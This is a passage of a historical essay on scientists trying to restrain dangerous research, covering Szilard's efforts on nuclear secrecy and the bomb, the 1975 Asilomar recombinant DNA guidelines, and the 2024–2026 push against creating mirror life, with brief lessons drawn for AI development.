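In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard, who had fled Germany for London that year, read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, and a large enough mass of the element would keep the chain going. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, so he saw the military use at once.

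Szilard applied for a British patent in the spring of 1934 without knowing which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He wanted £2,000 to test all the elements but could not get the money. The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in February 1936, after he warned of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

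Szilard said he gave the patent to the government because that was the only way to keep it from becoming public. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard mainly wanted official attention, since technical and security staff would have to see a secret military patent. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace records his view that the patent attracted very little attention. Her 2015 study of Szilard does not settle what his purpose was. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, she found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's notice.

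Wellerstein does not blame the officials. The patent depended on a process that nobody had observed, and many of its details were wrong. Szilard himself lost faith in it, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard cancelled the withdrawal five weeks after his letter.

Ord's concept of nearsightedness describes these years well, because Szilard spent them on the wrong elements. The work prepared him to recognise fission as the reaction he had been looking for, but this gave him only a small head start. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that once fission was public, three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction, all within about a week.

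### The pact to withhold papers

As early as 1935, Szilard had proposed a pact under which physicists would share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think action "premature" until it was too late, a dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was foreign to science.

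By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where the most important person to convince was Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate at Columbia University. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put the chance at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In March, experiments at Columbia showed that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, wanted to keep this secret. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and arranged for the *Physical Review* to delay publishing the papers.

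*Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the scheme from private papers and interviews. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but editors would delay printing until it was clear that publication could do no harm. In the meantime, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review* was especially useful because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office.

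The scheme could protect a physicist against a journal's delays but not against a rival who published, so it needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was doing the same experiments. Szilard had written to him on 2 February, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to him two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The proposal did not reach them until the end of the month.

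Joliot-Curie refused partly because he believed in open international science, and partly because he feared losing the credit and funding for nuclear power to anyone who broke the pact. He also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a plan which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team doubted that privately circulated copies would stay out of Germany, and thought a bomb was many years away. Their view of the bomb was reasonable given the evidence they had, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that makes one practical. Ord sees a conflict of interest in physicists who wanted to publish their own discoveries. That criticism is fair, but it does not invalidate their other reasons.

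Mistakes about who already knew the results also undermined secrecy. An American news agency had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already made the French discovery, so Joliot-Curie thought it was no longer secret. At Columbia, the head of physics decided to release the delayed papers partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, but Szilard had told that physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy.

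On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart thinks Soviet physicists may have done so for the same reason. Szilard had come close to an agreement, but it would probably have caused a delay of months rather than years, because others were quickly reaching the same idea.

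### Breit's committee

Szilard tried again in 1940 to keep research from being published. The American government would not help, and an admiral at a meeting on uranium suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they saw fit. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. At his urging, Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the easiest material for a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons graphite absorbs, but agreed when the head of his department later asked the same.

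Persuading authors one at a time did not stop every paper. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium, not having seen the connection with fission. Meanwhile Gregory Breit, a newly elected member of the US National Academy of Sciences, had used his seat on its research council to get a committee on publications appointed. He wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The committee's members read each paper by post, released the harmless ones and shared the rest only with a limited group, on the understanding that these would be published later with the original date and credit to the authors. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, and the government played no part.

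Breit had the backing of a national academy, which Szilard had lacked. His timing was also better, because France was collapsing as he sent his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The academy's contribution therefore cannot be separated from the war's. Breit also asked for less than the biologists who called a moratorium in the 1970s, since physicists could continue all their experiments.

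It is uncertain how much the secrecy achieved. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, abandoned it, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have corrected their error and conceivably changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

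Wellerstein also considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, but for a different reason. The campaign got physicists used to reviewing papers for security, and the government gradually took over their review system and made it part of the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein finds it significant that the system became permanent. The physicists who founded it had expected it to be temporary, and its permanence later worked against some of them.

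### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They went to Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians. An economist with access to the White House persuaded Szilard to approach President Roosevelt instead, and Einstein signed a letter dated 2 August. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

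The committee's record makes it hard to believe that the letter led to the Manhattan Project, though this is the usual account and *Leo Szilard*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, still gives it. The committee promised $6,000, which did not arrive until the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a technical subcommittee at its first meeting, because Congress might later object that several members were foreigners or recent citizens.

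Wellerstein dates the real turning point to 1941. British scientists had sent a report concluding that the United States could build a bomb, but Briggs did not pass it on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out what had happened and spoke to American scientists directly. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, then took over the work from Briggs's committee and sped it up. According to Ord, spending was about $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times that in the next three.

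Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have been built much earlier or later if Einstein had never signed the letter, since some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee. Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. She interviewed Wellerstein for her study, so their conclusions are not entirely independent, but the spending and the dates support both.

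Szilard wanted America to have the bomb before Germany did, so with the letter he tried to deal with the danger of atomic weapons by speeding up their development. This was reasonable given what he knew. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard, now at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, questioned the purpose of the bomb. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt warning of an arms race with Russia and arranged to meet Eleanor Roosevelt, who was to pass it on, but the President died before the meeting. Harry Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes told him that Congress would want results for its two billion dollars, that Russia might be easier to manage if America showed its strength,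 and that Russia had no uranium, according to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project.

The army was furious about the visit. To calm things down, the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, appointed a committee to consider the question officially. Its chairman was James Franck, a German Nobel laureate. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) lists the other members as Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. The committee finished on 11 June.

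The committee said it had no authority on national policy and argued from American interests. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and that the United States would be at a disadvantage in such a race because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. The committee therefore advised first revealing the bomb in an uninhabited place, to improve the chances of an international agreement. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes a fallback argument that if a race could not be avoided, America should delay its start for as long as possible to extend its lead.

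Franck took the report to Washington the next day to give it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one of Stimson's aides misled Franck, and Szilard never learned whether the report reached Stimson. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb, had a scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The panel did consider a demonstration but concluded, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb.

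Szilard then drafted a petition on moral grounds. The version of 17 July had 70 signatures, including his own. Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels, and Szilard reluctantly agreed. The editors of his *Reminiscences* cite a magazine investigation which found that Groves received the petition on 25 July and kept it until 1 August, when Truman was abroad and the bombing of Hiroshima was five days away.

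### Influence without power

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, concludes that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker", because Szilard and Bohr failed despite having prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders. Its best example is Bohr, who in 1944 asked Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was sympathetic in person but Churchill was not, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

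The success of Breit's committee fits the thesis, because physicists and editors already decided what to publish. The fight over the May-Johnson bill after the war is better evidence against it, because none of the scientists involved had a vote in Congress. The War Department had drafted the bill to govern atomic energy, and a committee of the House of Representatives held one day of hearings and heard only supporters. Szilard and the physicist Edward Condon lobbied Congress with advice from a trade union's legislative expert, while scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge organised and talked to the press. The committee had to reopen its hearings, the bill failed, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control. In *President's Message*, the Federation of American Scientists credits the scientists' lobbying for this, though it is describing its own history. It also admits that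 the scientists did not get the international control they wanted.

Bush, who had been central to getting the bomb built, pressed Stimson hard for international control, but his power was not enough to secure it either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better policymaking would probably not have achieved international control in 1945 and 1946, and that it would have taken radically different historical circumstances. If so, Bohr might have failed whatever office he held.

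Scientists without power also had large effects when they argued for building the bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, started the British programme with a memorandum, and Oliphant spurred on the American one by talking to influential people. Unlike Bohr, they were offering something that governments at war wanted. Scientists were also divided over restraint. Most of the chemists in Chicago would not sign Szilard's petition, and the four scientists whom the Interim Committee consulted could not recommend an alternative to using the bomb, so a politician who ignored the Franck Report could say that he was following scientific advice.

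In *Linkpost*, a review of Burja and Lerangis, Langosco (2022) accepts a weaker version of their claim, which is that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work with. The evidence supports this weaker version, since Szilard's one clear political victory came when he took advice from someone who knew Congress.

### What carries over to AI

Ord studied the bomb for lessons it might offer developers of other technologies, including AI. He lists large differences between the bomb and AI. The bomb was a weapon that states built in secret during a total war, whereas he expected companies and perhaps open academic groups to develop AI. He hoped that this would avoid a similar race. He treats the history as an account of a journey "in a nearby land", useful as a source of warnings but not as a detailed guide.

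Ord's most practical warning is that the leading AI developer may not have time to pause for safety work. Soviet spies obtained the main ideas of the Manhattan Project between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite the project's security. If AI secrets leak as fast, the leader will have almost no time before rivals catch up. Some people have suggested making AI powerful first and leaving the safety work until just before it reaches general intelligence, but Ord concludes that work on control has to go on alongside the work on capability. He acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this well, and that they had unusual help from communist sympathisers, but he guesses that spying will remain effective.

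Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean not expecting a dramatic result, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume slow progress and safety experts thought it conservative to assume fast progress.

Joliot-Curie's decision illustrates what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can release something dangerous, the group that thinks release is safest decides for all of them, even if most of the others disagree. A vote largely solves the problem. Fermi, Szilard and Teller held one, but it bound only those who took part, and the French did not. A pact among AI companies would likewise not bind a capable rival that was left out.

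The most useful episode for deciding who should study control may be one in which the scientists checked their own work. In 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The team did the calculations and decided that this was impossible. They were right, but wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and they had strong reasons to want that answer. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. For such cases, Ord proposes a second team that works through the problem separately and a "red team" whose job is to make the best case for stopping.

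## Biologists on recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1940 American physicists continued their fission experiments and kept the results to themselves. In 1974 American biologists instead announced a possible danger in public and asked everyone to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference could work out how to do them safely. Fifty years later another group of biologists asked for a lasting halt to work on "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to build. The 1974 group could have gone ahead with the experiments it was worried about almost at once, while the later group thought mirror life was at least ten years away.

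### Berg's cancelled experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began working on it because he thought an animal virus might carry genes into animal cells, just as viruses that infect bacteria sometimes carry genes from one bacterium to another. He chose SV40, a monkey virus. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz was also preparing to test whether SV40 genes would work inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

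Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Berg's group was about to put its genes into bacteria that can grow in people. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and had called off the experiment by early 1972. His group still made the hybrid DNA that year but did not put it into bacteria.

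A microbiologist had to raise the alarm because most of the people doing this work had trained in other fields. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Norman Zinder of Rockefeller University, who said that the early researchers came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

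In 1972 Andrew Lewis of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began receiving requests for a hybrid he had made from SV40 and a human virus. He was expected to share it as a scientific courtesy, but he did not want to send it to laboratories that lacked proper ventilation and containment. His director agreed to limit who could have it.

### The letter and the moratorium

Joining DNA soon became much easier. Researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoR1 cuts DNA so that the loose ends stick to each other, whichever organism they come from. By mid-1973 they had used bacteria to copy frog DNA. One of them, Herbert Boyer, described the methods that summer at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The audience was excited, and some of them immediately began to talk about hazards.

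They voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking for a group to examine the risks. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter and made it public. In response, the academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

In July 1974 Berg's committee published its own letter. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. This pause would last until an international conference had assessed the dangers. The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

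Grace found that some scientists disagreed with the moratorium but all of them kept to it. There are several likely reasons why the moratorium held when Szilard's pact had not. Joliot-Curie had heard of Szilard's plan late, from people who he thought did not speak for American physics. The biologists' request was published under the name of a national academy, and one historian wrote that its signatories read like a "Who's Who in molecular biology". It covered only some experiments, and a conference to end it was already planned. Unlike in Szilard's day, the leading scientific powers were not fighting each other, so a biologist who waited a few months mainly risked losing priority for a discovery.

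### How the rules worked

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Lawyers, reporters and government officials attended too. The organisers put new scientific results on the programme alongside the risks of recombinant DNA, partly because they thought the scientists would get bored discussing only risks.

The participants recommended that the research resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as safety cabinets and rooms where low air pressure keeps air from flowing out. Others were biological, such as using bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm.

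The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. There were four physical levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, and P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks, where workers changed their clothes and showered before leaving. There were also three biological levels for *E. coli*:

| Level | Host bacterium |
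|---|---|
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain that already does poorly in the human gut |
| EK2 | A strain with deliberate genetic weaknesses, so that at most one cell in 100 million can keep the added DNA going outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness researchers have also confirmed in animals or people |

A laboratory that wanted to copy random pieces of mouse DNA needed P3 and EK2. For monkey or human DNA, which was more likely to contain a virus that infects people, it needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Researchers could therefore offset weaker physical containment (P) with stronger biological containment (EK), or the reverse. They needed both because neither is enough alone. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million survived, a spill could leave 10,000 cells able to carry the new DNA. The guidelines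 also banned a few experiments, including any deliberate release into the environment.

The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants. They were not law, and the NIH had no general power over laboratories, but a researcher who ignored them could lose the means to do any research. By Fredrickson's account, the United States had by far the most molecular biologists, and the NIH was a major source of their funding. It also funded some leading European laboratories. Companies did not depend on NIH grants, but Grace reports that those outside the funding condition followed the guidelines voluntarily. The arrangement worked because a small field relied heavily on one funder, and it would have been much weaker if most of the work had been in industry.

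### Whether Asilomar worked

None of the feared organisms appeared. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as evidence came in, and by 2015 they put few constraints on this kind of research.

The guidelines did not necessarily prevent a disaster. If the rules alone had been holding back a real danger, accidents should have become more common as the rules loosened, and they did not. Biologists have since learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so recombinant organisms are less novel than they seemed. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued at the time that natural organisms would outcompete them. He appears to have been right, but in 1975 his argument was one speculation among several, and it was reasonable to delay the research for a few months to check.

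The effort had some lasting benefit even though the danger was small. Berg and the geneticist George Church both name better laboratory safety as one of its most important results. Grace argues that the moratorium and most of the other measures were of little use unless the hazard was real, and she counts laboratory safety as the main exception.

Asilomar is less encouraging for people who want to prepare decades ahead. Grace compared it with Berger's six features and found that it lacked some of the most discouraging ones. Many eminent scientists were worried. The organisers were responding to experiments that a colleague had planned for the following months, and they considered little beyond immediate dangers. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to stop and think once a danger is close and specific, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do so fifteen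 years early.

### Weapons, judges and legislators

The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda. Berg later defended the decision, saying that time was short and that such applications were speculative and not imminent. His point about time was fair, since the conference had four days to agree on laboratory rules. Peterson adds that fear of biological weapons was fading in the early 1970s because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress towards a ban. The fear was still warranted, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built up a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. However, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace's generation of researchers that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones. The conference left out an important subject, but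 laboratory guidelines would not have restrained a secret military programme.

The scientists were also judging their own work, which they had an interest in continuing. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. Grace notes that assessing the risks required expertise in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, much of which the participants probably lacked. But the rules turned out stricter than necessary, whereas a self-interested group would be expected to make them too lax. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had signed the moratorium letter but then changed his mind and voted against the organisers' final statement, as did Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen.

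The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that lay people could have played a larger part. In the summer of 1976, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The residents reached much the same answer as the molecular biologists, and because they had no careers in the field, their decision was harder to dismiss as self-serving.

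Finally, critics suspected that the scientists had regulated themselves to keep Congress from doing it. Grace lists the prospect of legislation among the factors that seemed to matter, along with the risk that researchers would be legally liable for accidents. In Peterson's more favourable account, the scientists broadly agreed that the public would trust their research only if they accepted some explicit government regulation. Both can be true, since a funding agency's rules are a form of government regulation that scientists can influence more easily than a statute. Self-regulation did not prevent a political fight. Fredrickson, who issued the 1976 guidelines as NIH director, writes of "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety", with hearings, lawsuits and bills in towns, states and Congress. Congress never passed a law on the subject.

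In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference and discuss the future of biotechnology. This time the agenda included weapons, the use of AI in biology, and the building of artificial cells. The 1975 participants had agreed on a single set of rules, but this group produced a collection of separate appeals. They came closest to unanimity on mirror life. According to a report in *Science*, nobody argued that the benefits of creating it would outweigh the risks.

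### What a mirror bacterium might do

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of its main components, with DNA and RNA made of "right-handed" units and proteins made of "left-handed" ones. Mirror life would be an organism in which every such molecule had the opposite form. A laboratory might be able to make one, but evolution could not produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

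*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) warns about mirror life, concentrating on mirror bacteria, and is supported by a long technical report. A mirror bacterium by itself would work exactly as its natural counterpart does. The trouble would come from its interactions with other organisms, because living things recognise, attack and eat each other using molecules that fit together, and mirror-image molecules would not fit natural ones.

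A mirror bacterium could not use many of the nutrients that natural bacteria live on. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on those alone. Many natural environments, and the bodies of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow. Genetic engineers could also modify a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary sugar.

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally recognises and clears them. To make antibodies, it usually has to cut their proteins into pieces. Experiments have found that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably prompt the body to make antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants without needing the special adaptation to a host that limits most natural diseases to a few species.

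Outside a host, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. Many predators might be unable to digest it, and most of the antibiotics that microbes use against each other might not work. With so few natural enemies, it could spread like an invasive species, evolving as it went, and keep reinfecting people and crops from the soil and water. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The resistance to viruses follows almost directly from chemistry, while the prediction that mirror bacteria would compete successfully in the wild depends on ecological guesses.

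Adamala and colleagues differ most from the biologists of 1975 in their view of safeguards. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that exists only in the laboratory, the same idea as the weakened strains in the NIH guidelines. Adamala and colleagues reject this solution because the bacterium might evolve out of its dependence, and because once someone had built a safe version, others could remove the safeguard or copy the method without it. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could spread them through whole ecosystems. They conclude that the only adequate protection is never to create the organism.

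### The signatories and their requests

The article had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to a piece two of them wrote for Think Global Health. Most had at first been sceptical that the risk was serious. Several had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves, which makes the warning more credible because they were arguing against their own research plans. Once again, the alarm came from neighbouring fields. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, an article in The Scientist, describes how synthetic biologists, who design and build biological systems, lost enthusiasm for the goal as they discussed it with other scientists. Deepa Agashe, who studies bacterial evolution, drew attention to bacteria that live on light and carbon dioxide, whose mirror versions would be largely unaffected by the world's sugars having the wrong shape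 for them.

Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. It would mean combining two lines of research. Chemists are making ever larger mirror molecules, including sizeable working proteins, while biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from non-living parts, which nobody has managed. Once biologists can do that, they could use the same method with mirror parts. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years and quotes Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, who thinks it is probably a long way off but says that nobody knows how many of the steps will be hard. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, from the research institute RAND, still put it 10 to 30 years ahead.

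The group asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They asked funders to state publicly that they would not fund such work. They also wanted to stop anyone from making two of the ingredients, a complete set of mirror genes and a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring who buys the chemical units of mirror DNA. They proposed no new limits on most research into mirror molecules, because these last a long time in the body and could make useful drugs. They also proposed none on most work with ordinary, non-mirror artificial cells.

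### The response in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two university teams that sought to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that several American funders said after the warning that they would not support attempts to create mirror life. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was one of them, according to *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, on the aggregator Particle News.

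Researchers seem to have stopped as well. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, said that virtually everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a press report reprinted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, likewise knew of no group actively trying. However, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell.

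Eleven of the authors became advisers to a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has since organised or supported much of the discussion. More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. That October the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy institute, recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges from scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

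International bodies took up the subject in 2026. The World Health Organization published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the UN's panel on AI, warned that laboratories had already built several of the basic mirror parts, and that further progress could allow more people to attempt the rest. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on biological risks, also lists a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation that mirror organisms should never be created, and a British government commitment to work on the risks. The fund and the Carnegie Endowment planned a summit in Singapore for September 2026. Founders Pledge, which gives money to the fund, called the summit the leading near-term chance of consensus on a ban on making mirror ribosomes,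 a key component, in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

This is an impressive record for two years, but the endorsements are not all independent. The same fund supported many of the meetings. Matthew Nicotra, who signed the *Science* article, also worked on both of RAND's publications, and RAND's strategy takes the expert warning as its starting point without testing it. So far the result is mostly statements and refusals to fund the research. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and seek an understanding with China first of all. They also argue that secrecy would be useless and destabilising, because the materials and skills exist all over the world. Unlike Szilard, who had hoped to control a danger by keeping it secret, they think openness would let countries trust each other.

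### Where scientists disagree

Hardly anyone defends creating mirror bacteria, but critics object to the certainty of the warning and to how early in the research the restrictions would begin. The US National Academies brought the two sides together at a two-day workshop in September 2025, at the fund's request, and published the discussion as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). It records the opinions of individuals, not the academies' own conclusions.

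Karl Thompson, a participant, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views differed on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Nicholas Adams, one of the two chairs, suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating organism. Participants disagreed widely about how the immune system would respond, and nobody knew whether natural predators would attack mirror cells. Romy Chakraborty considered it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The AI researchers at Villa Serbelloni had taken the same position in 1972, but the meeting where Chakraborty spoke also called for a research programme to narrow the disagreement.

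The hardest dispute is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Chemists now have to make mirror proteins piece by piece. A mirror ribosome could make them in quantity, which would help drug research. It might also make a mirror cell much easier to build, because ribosomes consist partly of protein and could help to make more ribosomes. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, told the workshop that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line, and the WHO says that some scientists hold the same view. Others replied that major technical hurdles could remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell. If so, a ban would prevent useful research for little extra safety.

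Adamala and colleagues had proposed to block complete sets of mirror genes and proteins, which come later in the process than the ribosome. Drawing the line earlier gives more margin for error but prevents more research, and nobody can calculate where to draw it without knowing how hard the remaining steps are. James Smith of the fund asked for unambiguous milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. That would work only if everyone agreed on the milestones in advance.

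### What each group could know

In 1975 the biologists had a technique that worked but little idea of what it might produce. They could find out fairly quickly by feeding a weakened strain to animals to see whether it survived, and by doing mild experiments before riskier ones. The guidelines allowed for this by starting strict and letting the NIH loosen them as results came in. Collingridge later recommended much the same approach for new technologies in general.

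The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 had no organism to study, but they knew what it would consist of, because a mirror bacterium is by definition the mirror image of a known one. Early warnings are rarely this specific, and someone preparing for AI in 1972 could not have said what kind of program to prepare for. Chemists can already make some parts of a mirror bacterium. They can, for example, expose immune cells to mirror proteins or test whether enzymes from natural predators can break those proteins down. These tests can reduce the uncertainty without creating anything that reproduces.

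Biologists cannot settle the question by experiment, because the decisive experiment would be to build the mirror organism. Kalra and colleagues argue that containment might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds, and that few reliable signs would warn that success was near. If so, the method used for recombinant DNA in 1975 would not work for mirror life. Researchers would have no mild version to start with, and nobody could correct the mistake of loosening the rules too far. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reports that detection may now be possible. That might improve the odds a little, but detection would come only after the organism had been made.

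Acting early was easier for the mirror life researchers because no company sells products that depend on mirror bacteria, few scientists have built careers on them, and most of the expected benefits are available from mirror molecules alone. Berg's colleagues gave up promising experiments for most of a year when they could have done them that month, whereas the researchers who have renounced mirror cells have not yet had to give up anything they were able to do. The mirror ribosome will probably be their first real sacrifice, because it has uses of its own and may be possible to build much sooner than a living mirror cell.

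## Cryptographers and the quantum computer

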